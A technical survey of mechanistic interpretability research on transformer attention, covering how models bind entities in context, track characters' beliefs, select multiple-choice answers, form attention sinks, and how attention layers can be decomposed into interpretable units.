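The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the vector might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. The researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. The patched model did not answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier vector must therefore have held something that the model still had to look up. The later patch also rules out the possibility that the model never names a food that isn't in the text.

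With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost fully determined Gemma 2 2B's answer when the inserted vector pointed to the first or last group. When the vector pointed to the middle of the list, the mechanism accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the vector pointed to, which suggests that the positional mechanism locates a group only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. The model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last word of its group, on the reflexive one when it was the first, and on both when it was in between.

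The pattern was similar in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two of the models did all ten. The tasks used fixed templates, but varying the wording of each group didn't change the result.

Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another in chosen layers. It supports the distinction between the two precise mechanisms, lexical and reflexive. When the answer came first in its group, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the question word, such as "jam", from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Blocking this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came later, accuracy was still 90 per cent even with the question word blocked from attending to any of the listed words in every layer. The lexical mechanism can work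 from the question word alone, while the reflexive one needs an extra retrieval step first.

### How well the three mechanisms predict answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives a score to the candidate answer in each group i:

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and each statement in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 otherwise. The curve's width σ depends on p, and the weights w_L and w_R depend on l and r. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

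They fitted this formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers on a task about musicians, averaged separately for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula scored an average of 0.95 on combinations left out of the fitting. A rule that always picks the group at p scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 exaggerates the need for the other two mechanisms, because the simple positional model allows no uncertainty about the group. A positional model with a bell curve but no lexical or reflexive term averaged about 0.76. That is still well below 0.95, and removing one term at a time had the expected effects. Without the reflexive term, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 when it came last. However, all these figures come from patched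 runs in which the three mechanisms disagree. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with whichever of the other two was stronger, the model consistently chose the word both favored.

The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 groups, and the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the positional mechanism was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this might explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts, though they didn't test this on ordinary documents.

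*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) located some of this matching in Llama 3.1-8B. Using texts that place nine objects in nine boxes, it found only nine heads that attend to the right box at least 30 per cent of the time. In these heads' queries and keys, the group number usually took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity nine or ten. Swapping two boxes' coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention from one box to the other, and swapping them in both moved most of it. The same swap in random subspaces did almost nothing. This is good evidence that the positional and lexical mechanisms both act through the QK circuit, partly in separate directions. The box always came after its object, so the experiment didn't test the reflexive mechanism.

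### Lookbacks and characters' beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general pattern behind these lookups. In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside some useful content, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the payload, an attention head matches the pointer in its query with the address in its keys, then copies the payload through its OV circuit. An induction head needs only one such copy, because the current token supplies the query.

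The researchers studied this in short stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink, for example Bob a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one character believes a container holds. It should answer "unknown" if the character couldn't have seen the container being filled. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer takes two lookbacks:

1. The "coffee" position holds the order numbers of Carla and the cup as an address, with the drink's own order number, "second", as the payload. The last token holds matching pointers to Carla and the cup and retrieves "second".
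2. "Second" then becomes a pointer, which the last token uses to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test the second step, Prakash and colleagues wrote another story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so that the right answer is "tea". They then copied the last token's vector from this story into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 examples, so the vector already contained the answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories and can't be explained by a vector that already held "tea". The theory predicts this result, because at that stage the vector contains only "first", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

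A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds a third lookback. The researchers copied vectors from a story with this sentence into one where Bob can't see Carla. Replacing the vectors of the visibility sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. Between these ranges, only replacing both sets worked. This fits a lookback, since the model can't use a new address without a matching pointer. The payload is less certain, but it seems to contain the order number of the character Bob can see.

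Prakash and colleagues also report results for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. The experiments used stories that the models answered correctly, so they don't explain the models' failures. The stories also had only two characters, and the drink always came last. Looking up an order number works well under those conditions. Results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that in longer stories the pointer would need to contain more than an order number.

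### Choosing an answer

Multiple-choice questions need a different kind of match. In the World War II example from the previous section, the model has to select the correct option and then give its letter, but the question doesn't name an option or its place in the list.

Kamath and colleagues suspected that the model first copies "B" from the option's label to "1945". At the end of the prompt, a head would then attend to "1945" because it carries a "correct answer" feature, and copy the "B" stored there. That "B" would lead later heads to the label itself. The QK attributions described earlier fit the step that relies on the "correct answer" feature. Part of the heads' tendency to attend to this feature comes from the query-side bias, so that part is present in any context.

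In the steering tests, the researchers changed the "correct answer" feature on every token from the start of one answer to the start of the next, so the tests don't show that the feature at "1945" alone determines the choice. They also don't test whether the letter is stored at that token.

An earlier experiment on another model makes that part more plausible. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", followed by a film review to classify. They copied vectors from a prompt where the letters were swapped. Replacing only the vectors at the end of each option, on "ative" or "itive" and the space after it, was almost enough to make the model give the other letter. These tokens and the order of the options were the same in both prompts, so the vectors must have contained the letter itself and not just a binding ID.

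The head that selects multiple-choice answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a much wider use. Luger and colleagues looked at the texts where it was most active, and none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. The head also helped with sentiment classification and with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key side had features for content the model had marked as relevant, and the query side had features for being about to produce such content. The OV circuit then copied what was stored at the key position, much as an induction head does.

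Different features were active in each kind of text. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature is almost at right angles to other features for relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions, which explains how one head can respond to all of them. The researchers think the head probably does one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. Their evidence comes from a handful of examples, and they don't have a description of that job precise enough to test on every text.

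### Facts from the text and facts from the weights

To answer the question about Bob's city, the model has to find in the text that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand and recall from its weights that the capital is Bangkok. It also has to recall the answer to "The Colosseum is in" from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the word "Rome" for a head to find.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that when models recall such facts, lower MLP layers first add many attributes to the vector at the subject. For the Colosseum, these might include Rome, Italy and gladiators. Attention layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt and carry it to the last token. The attention layers often store part of the knowledge too, because their weights map certain subjects to certain attributes.

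Both kinds of lookup therefore end with attention reading the answer from an earlier position. In "Bob loves jam", the answer is the token at that position, while in the Colosseum example, earlier layers had to put the answer there first.

Some of the evidence comes from blocking attention between tokens in certain layers. If the model fails when the last token can't attend to the subject, information must normally pass between them in those layers. Geva and colleagues point out that a block with no effect doesn't show that the two positions never exchange information, because the information may already have moved in an earlier layer.

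Attention and MLP layers may also contribute differently to factual recall in different model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token. The paper argues that an earlier test didn't suppress attention's influence enough, so its own test blocked the output of each kind of layer directly. Early attention layers also mattered in the DeepSeek models it tested.

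Blocking early attention could prevent recall even if the MLP layers, rather than the attention weights, stored all the facts. If a tokenizer splits a name into several pieces, attention has to combine them before an MLP layer can recognise the name. Comparing one-token subjects with longer ones would help to show whether this explains the result.

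## Why heads attend to the first token

Many heads in large models give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Induction heads, for example, do this when they find no match, and the Gemma 7B head described earlier does it unless the previous token is an apostrophe. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

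Researchers had noticed by 2019 that heads often attend to the first token, and called the pattern names such as "null attention" and "no-op". Xiao and colleagues later introduced the term "attention sink" after trying to save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of the oldest tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens were discarded, and that keeping four of them prevented this.

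Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the first token receives almost 80 per cent of all attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B. They measured something slightly different, the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token. They averaged each head's attention to that token over the first 64 positions of 170 texts, and 78 per cent of the model's 16,128 heads averaged more than 80 per cent. The average over all heads must therefore be at least 63 per cent, whereas a head that spread its attention evenly would average about 7 per cent. In the smaller 70B and 8B models, 73 and 46 per cent of heads passed the same threshold.

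### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun and colleagues traced the process in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It begins with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention weight for itself is 1 in every head. Each attention layer therefore multiplies the first token's vector by a fixed matrix, the sum of the heads' OV matrices, whatever text follows. In the early layers, this pushes the vector towards a direction s.

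One or two early MLP layers respond very strongly to that direction. These layers multiply two projections of their input together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For a few entries k of the residual stream, the output is approximately

mₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)² = λₖ d cos²θ

where x is the normalised vector, d is its number of entries, θ is the angle between x and s, and λₖ is a very large constant. A token whose cosine with s is ten times higher gets a hundred times the output. The result is a massive activation, a value in the thousands in a few entries of the stream. These values stay in the stream until a late layer adds their negatives. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer creates them and the MLP in the 31st of 32 layers cancels them.

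Normalisation then removes most of what distinguishes the token. Suppose a stream of 4,096 entries contains the values 2,000 and 1,500, and every other entry is 1. RMSNorm rescales the vector to length 64, which turns the two large values into 51 and 38 and the others into about 0.026, so the small entries barely affect the head's key. The large entries keep nearly the same ratio from text to text, so the normalised vector and the key computed from it are almost constant. In the heads that form sinks, the queries of other tokens align more closely with this key than with the ordinary keys.

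A token's position matters much more than which word it is. In seven models, Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item at the start of a text, and over 98 per cent of the items developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters. Full stops and newlines can also become sinks later in a text. In the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

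*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump in Qwen3-4B, where the massive activation appears in layer 7. This model has no special opening token, so the first token is an ordinary word. The normalisation's learned scale also contributes by enlarging the entries where the first token's vector is concentrated. Attention sinks appear in layer 8.

GPT-2 small builds its sink from different parts. Its queries include a learned constant, or bias, which adds the same amount to a token's score whichever position is reading. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first MLP layer turns the position vector of the first position into massive activations, and that the resulting key matches the query bias. They tested this by altering one part at a time:

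| Change to GPT-2 small | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second one's position vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Disconnect the keys from the three massive entries | 0.367 |
| Disconnect the keys from three random entries | 0.563 |

The controls make this a convincing account of GPT-2 small. But many models without a query bias or without position vectors still form sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that there is no universal circuit. A repair that works on a trained GPT-2 may have no effect on a Llama model.

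### A way for a head to do nothing

If different models reach the same result by different routes, training probably rewards the result itself. The most common explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Giving every token a low score wouldn't change that, but the head can attend to a token with a very short value vector, which adds little to the head's output.

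Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95, and that token's value has length 0.1. The other tokens share the remaining 0.05 and have values of length 2. The head's output then has length at most 0.095 + 0.1, or about 0.2. Without the first token, the other tokens would share the full weight, and the output could be ten times as long. Attending mostly to the first token is therefore close to doing nothing.

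The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B fits this explanation. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plot, the opening token's value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream when it attends to an apostrophe and very little otherwise. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that, in computer code, attends to a variety of tokens but, in Wikipedia articles, attends almost entirely to the first token.

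Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a simple task of this kind requires a sink. Each sequence has a content-free opening token, one trigger token and several ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the trigger and all the ordinary tokens before it, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a single-layer softmax model does this with a small enough error, it must give the opening token nearly all its attention at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to one as desired.

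The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the model leaves some attention on ordinary tokens at a position where it must output zero. Its value and output matrices must then map those tokens to nearly zero. But at the trigger, the same matrices must pass on those tokens' content, so the assumption fails. Where the output must be zero, the model can therefore safely attend only to the first token, because it never has to output that token's content.

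The weaker result for deeper models guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions other than the trigger. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly with no sink, by replacing softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The theorem therefore shows that normalised weights make a sink necessary when the same head must sometimes copy content and sometimes output nothing, but it doesn't show how many heads in a language model must do both.

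### Slowing the blending of tokens

Barbero and colleagues think idle heads benefit the whole model because attention blends information from different positions, and repeated blending can make the positions hard to tell apart. Suppose a network has only attention layers and no residual stream. The first token has the value 0, the second has the value 1, and in every layer the second attends equally to both. The gap between them shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and after ten layers it is less than 0.001.

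Researchers call this *rank collapse*. If V is a table with one row per position and V̄ is a table of the same size in which every row is the average row of V, rank collapse means that

‖V − V̄‖ < Δ

for some small Δ, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Without a residual stream or nonlinear functions, this distance falls exponentially with depth. Real transformers have both, so Barbero and colleagues also consider a weaker condition called *representational collapse*. In a text that ends with the same token twice, the vectors of the two copies become nearly identical as the text before them grows. Rank collapse implies this, because two vectors that each lie within Δ/2 of the average are within Δ of each other.

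To connect blending to attention weights, they calculate an upper limit on how much a small change to token i's input can alter token j's vector after L layers. This is their over-squashing bound (over-squashing is the loss of information when a network squeezes many tokens into few vectors):

‖∂xⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂xᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ_paths (ā₁ × ā₂ × … × ā_L)

Each path leads from i to j in L steps, one per layer, and each step either stays at a position or moves to a later one. The factor ā for a step is its attention weight summed over all heads, plus 1 if the step stays in place, because the residual stream carries the vector forward. C limits how much any layer can magnify a change.

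For example, suppose a model has one head, two layers and three tokens, and the second token changes. The change can reach the third token in the first layer or in the second. If every position spreads its attention evenly, these two paths contribute 4/9 and 1/2 to the bound, or about 0.94 in total. If the second and third positions each give the first token 0.9 and divide the rest evenly among the other tokens they can attend to, the total is about 0.11. Leaving C aside, the sink lowers the bound by a factor of almost nine. The first token's own influence grows, but its normalised vector is almost the same in every text, so it passes on little information.

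Barbero and colleagues tested Gemma 7B directly, because the upper bound treats the attention weights as fixed and doesn't show how much the real sensitivity falls. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare, which kept the number of tokens the same, and measured how much the vectors at all positions and layers changed. When they repeated the test without the special opening token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. On prompts that asked for the sum of a list of numbers, removing the opening token brought the final vectors closer to their average, and this effect grew with the length of the list.

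These results fit the theory, but they may have occurred only because removing the opening token broke Gemma. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the special token always in first place, and removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its opening token in the same way, the test compares a working model with a damaged one. Models trained without a fixed opening token reached a similar loss, about 2.7, and 65 per cent of their heads formed sinks on whatever token came first.

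The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and after training on longer texts. The three Llama 3.1 models fit the first prediction, although they differ in several ways. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different maximum text lengths. Sinks were almost absent with a maximum of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer texts, while validation losses stayed similar.

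### Training models without one of the causes

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if, on average, it gave more than 30% of its attention to a single token in the first half of a 64-token input.

| Training recipe | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
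|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| 8 dimensions per head instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Sandwich normalisation also rescales each layer's output before adding it to the stream, so no layer can add a huge value. The largest activation fell by 86 per cent, but almost as many heads had sinks. DynamicTanh limits each entry separately and can't shrink the ordinary entries when others are large, yet even more heads formed sinks. Sinks therefore usually form through massive activations, but when these are suppressed, models mark the first token in another way.

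Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, reached a similar conclusion from the timing of sinks in Qwen3. The sink formed at layer 3 on 10 of 50 prompts and at layer 7 on the other 40. The massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, too late to explain the sinks at layer 3. They also found that the overall pattern of variation among the tokens' vectors changes two to three layers before a sink forms. Editing this pattern weakened later sinks in two models but strengthened them in a third.

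Head dimension had one of the largest effects on sinks in the 7-billion-parameter models. Sun and colleagues suggest that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the ordinary keys. Shrinking each head without adding more heads also reduces total attention capacity, which alone could have caused the drop in sinks. When they kept the total dimension fixed, the effect was smaller but still large. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 11.0 per cent of heads had sinks, compared with 46.0 per cent for 32 heads of 128. The table gives one figure per recipe with no spread across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two, such as the one for sandwich normalisation, may be noise.

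In the last row of the table, the model trained to predict only at distant positions had sinks in few of its heads. This is harder to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues, because such a model should need sinks most if they protect long texts from too much blending. Extending the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens while still training on early positions raised the sink ratio only from 42.1 to 46.0 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. But they measured sinks on 64-token inputs, and the model in the last row was never trained to predict at such early positions, so its heads might behave differently beyond position 1,024.

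Rizwan and colleagues made a similar change to the training objective in much smaller models, with about a million parameters, trained to find a value hidden among filler tokens. The first token received 31.6 per cent of the attention when training rewarded predictions at every position, but only 4.9 per cent when it rewarded just the final answer. Accuracy on the answer was about the same. Evenly spread attention would give the first token about 4.4 per cent on average, so the sink had practically disappeared. This fits the no-op explanation, because keeping irrelevant information out matters less at positions where the model isn't trained to predict anything.

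### Gated attention

If heads use the first token as an off switch, a model with a better off switch shouldn't need it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's weighted sum of values by a gate before the output matrix:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ ⊙ σ(xᵢW_G)

Here xᵢ is the normalised vector at the reading position, W_G is a learned matrix, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. With the gate, attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent averaged over layers, and from 83 to 4 per cent in one layer.

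Gating also lowered perplexity, from 6.03 to 5.76 in a model with 15 billion parameters. Using about as many extra parameters for more heads lowered it only to 5.95. The gated model could also train at higher learning rates that made the ordinary model fail. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as a single linear map, so these gains don't show that sinks are harmful.

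Sun and colleagues confirmed that gating reduces sinks in their own 7-billion-parameter setup. With a gate for every entry of a head's output, only 4.5 per cent of heads had sinks, and perplexity was 10.0. With a single gate per token shared by all heads, 31.2 per cent of heads had sinks, which suggests that each head needs its own gate. The share was above 41 per cent when the gates didn't depend on the input, and also when they depended only on position. These results support the idea that a sink lets a head write something or nothing, depending on the context.

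In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in their million-parameter models. Gating lowered average attention to the first token only from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent. Three runs of the ungated model, which differed only in their random starting points, gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent, so they call the comparison inconclusive. They suspect the gates hadn't learned to close, because the average gate value was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' much longer training. Training the small models for longer would test this. Gating worked in two separate studies of models with billions of parameters, so this result is better evidence about small, briefly trained models than about gating in general.

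### Useful, necessary or removable

Models seem to need a way to switch heads off, and ordinary softmax models do this by using the first token as a sink. Ran-Milo's theorem assumes that a head can output nothing only through its attention weights. A gate provides another way, so gated models can lose their sinks without contradicting the theorem. Sun and colleagues say that sinks can be removed without measurable damage to language modelling. Their gated models support this, but their models with smaller heads don't, because perplexity got worse along with the loss of sinks.

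This could also reconcile the gating results with Barbero and colleagues' theory, since a closed gate limits blending as a sink does. A direct test would repeat the "greatest" and "best" experiment on models trained with and without gates, and compare how far the change spreads. This test would avoid removing a token that either model had learned to rely on.

Weakening sinks in a trained model may even help. Shi and colleagues zeroed the entries of the attention layers' input that normalisation enlarges most. Without further training, this slightly raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to about 64.9. They recommend weakening sinks rather than eliminating them.

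Some results don't fit a purely softmax-based explanation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learnable sink, an extra option in the softmax that can absorb attention without being a real token. In some heads, it took over much of the attention that had gone to the first token, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Either those heads gain something else from the first token, or training didn't push them strongly enough to switch.

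*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state and has no softmax attention. Ran-Milo cited earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models. The newer analysis derives an equivalent of attention weights from the model's state updates, so its sink scores aren't directly comparable with those of transformers. If the finding holds up, normalised attention weights can't be the only reason models favour the first token.

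## Whether the attention head is the right unit

Researchers usually describe an attention circuit as a set of heads, each with its own function. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that has more than one. Earlier work had identified it as one of the heads involved in line breaks, where it attends from a newline to the previous newline and helps compute the width of the line between them. Across a wide range of texts, they found that it also joins years and words that the tokenizer has split. For example, when the tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

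These three behaviors account for most of the examples the researchers saw. They also analyzed the head's queries, keys and outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each set separated into clusters that matched the behaviors. The researchers treat this only as a way to generate hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention score. They haven't done a more direct test, which would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check whether together they reproduce the original.

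When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff, and QK attribution on individual examples did not reveal it. The attributions paired a query feature for the last three digits with a key feature for "1", which suggests that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. Each attribution explains one pair of tokens in one text, so even correct explanations for 1776 and 1850 would not show that the behavior stops at 1986.

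### Several jobs in one head

A head that performs several unrelated jobs is called polysemantic, like a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. A polysemantic head may not involve superposition, whereas a polysemantic neuron always does.

A neuron can only write to the residual stream along one direction, w. If its activation is 3 on both academic citations and Korean text, it adds 3w in both cases. Later layers can distinguish the two cases only by also using the outputs of other neurons, so the information is spread over several neurons in superposition.

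A head with 64 dimensions can write along 64 independent directions. Suppose that along two of them it writes (1, 0) when it joins a year and (0, 1) when it joins a word. A later component that reads only the first number will respond to years but not words, without needing any other head. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their line-width head works like this or shares its jobs with other heads.

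Franco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ahmad and colleagues in which a single head performed several independent computations. Interventions along individual singular vectors could switch these computations on or off, which suggests that the computations used separate directions. But a head has a limited number of separate directions. When Franco and colleagues gave their toy model's head more feature pairs to match than it had dimensions, some features had to share directions.

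### Behaviors spread over several heads

In attention superposition, a behavior is spread over several heads, and none of them shows it alone. Suppose one head writes (1, 1) and another writes (1, −1) in the same situation. Their sum is (2, 0), so the second numbers cancel and only the first has any effect. Someone who studied either head alone would see a nonzero second number that the layer as a whole doesn't produce.

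Anthropic researchers had already built a toy model in which two heads performed five such behaviors. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for evidence in a real language model with 18 layers. They describe their results as preliminary. Their method, the multi-token transcoder, learns features that can use the attention weights of several heads at once. The strength of a feature s at position i is

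zₛ(i) = Σⱼ (Σₖ λₛₖ aₖᵢⱼ) fₛ(j)

Here fₛ(j) is the feature's strength at the position it comes from, aₖᵢⱼ is the attention weight that head k gives position j, and λₛₖ is how much the feature relies on that head. The transcoder multiplies zₛ(i) by a learned direction and sums the results over all features to approximate the layer's output.

The researchers then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

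However, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. Such an example would be a specific behavior that makes no sense in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The heads that compare a character count with the line width don't qualify, because each is understandable by itself. The 2025 experiment is compatible with this, since it shows only that features are more efficient when they can combine heads.

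Redundancy between heads could explain part of the 2025 result. Suppose two heads both copy repeated names. One feature is enough to represent this if it can use both heads, but the restricted version needs a feature for each head. This doubles the number of active features, even though each head's function is clear. Redundancy is a less natural explanation for the restricted version's connections between unrelated tokens.

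*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the attention layers of Pythia-160M into thousands of small units, one of which performs induction only for the word "you". Two of the original heads contribute almost equally to this unit, so the behavior is spread across heads. But both are recognisable induction heads, so this is not a confirmed example of a behavior hidden across heads.

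He and colleagues also counted how many original heads it took to account for 90 per cent of each unit. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. These figures come from their appendix, but their main text says that only about 25 per cent of units are spread over several heads. The count depends on the units their method learned, so it doesn't directly measure how the original model divides its work.

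A behavior may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, first separately and then together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, at the same error. This is the saving we would expect if every active feature appeared in both layers, because the separate autoencoders would count each one twice. They chose these layers because they had the clearest induction heads, so other pairs may have less in common. The result is good evidence that the two layers carry related information, but not that either layer's part can't be interpreted alone.

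### Replacing heads with learned units

For MLP layers, researchers can train transcoders whose features are often easier to interpret than the original neurons. No equally good replacement exists for attention layers. Existing methods differ mainly in whether they are meant to explain what the layer writes, which tokens it reads from, or both.

| Method | What goes in | What it learns | What it leaves out |
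|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | The layer's output at one position | Directions that the layer writes | Why heads attend where they do |
| Multi-token transcoder | The residual stream at all positions and the original attention weights | Features, the heads that move them, and directions to write | Why heads attend where they do |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | The residual stream at all positions | New attention weights and units that each write one direction | A simple account of its own QK circuits |
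| QK diagonalization | Queries and keys | Pairs of features that produce the attention scores | What the head carries |

An attention-output SAE is the easiest to train because it needs only one position at a time. However, its features have no fixed connection to particular heads, and they show only the position where the output appears. When Jermyn and colleagues added these features to attribution graphs, the graphs showed the layer and position where attention acted. This helped less than they had expected, because they could often guess the new features from the ones already in the graph.

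Multi-token transcoders show where information comes from and where it goes. One feature attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be reversed, and its output changed sign at the reversal. Many features also gave positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one. An ordinary head can't do this, because attention weights are never negative, but a feature can subtract one head's attention weights from another's. The researchers don't know what this combination of positive and negative weights is for.

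The same study tested whether features should be chosen with attention in mind. Choosing the features with an ordinary SAE and then moving each one through a single head gave results that were harder to interpret, usually with similar or worse error for the same number of active features. This suggests that what a head carries is connected to where it reads, so a method that treats them separately may miss the natural units.

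In April 2025, He and colleagues introduced Lorsa, a method that learns new attention weights. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, 64 of which are active at any token. In Llama 3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units, 128 of which are active at any token. The replacement layers have eight times as many parameters as the originals. Each unit reads one direction and writes one direction, but groups of 64 or 128 units share a QK circuit to save parameters.

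The Lorsa units recovered many known behaviors, including induction, succession, copy suppression and attention sinks. He et al. had a language model describe units from examples and then predict their behavior on other texts. They compared the accuracy of these predictions with that for SAE features of Pythia's attention outputs. The predictions were significantly more accurate for Lorsa units in 6 of 24 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 3, with no significant difference in the rest. This is evidence that the units are about as interpretable as SAE features.

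The clearest new finding was in arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama 3.1-8B carried information about the first number to the last position. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Three other units did the same for 62. The model can therefore identify a number by combining several approximate descriptions.

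Lorsa has several weaknesses. Most of its units never become active, which wastes computation. Wang and colleagues, who measured the effective rank of attention outputs, report that fewer units stay inactive if their directions are initialized in the active subspace. In addition, He and colleagues failed to find pairs of units that compose through queries or keys, as a previous-token head and an induction head do. And because Lorsa learns its own attention weights, a unit can predict the layer's output well even if its attention has different causes from that of the original heads.

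QK diagonalization tries to explain the attention weights themselves. It rewrites the score as

sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₘ qₘ(i) kₘ(j)

where qₘ and kₘ are the strengths of the mth query feature and the mth key feature. Each query feature interacts with only one key feature. With 50 active features on each side, there are at most 50 products to examine instead of the 2,500 in ordinary QK attribution.

Jermyn and colleagues couldn't get this method to work well with one-dimensional features. It either reproduced the attention weights poorly or needed too many active features. However many features the researchers added, nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand, all related to induction. Some of these were interesting by themselves, such as one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. The researchers suspected that pairs of single directions are too simple to describe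 how heads distribute attention.

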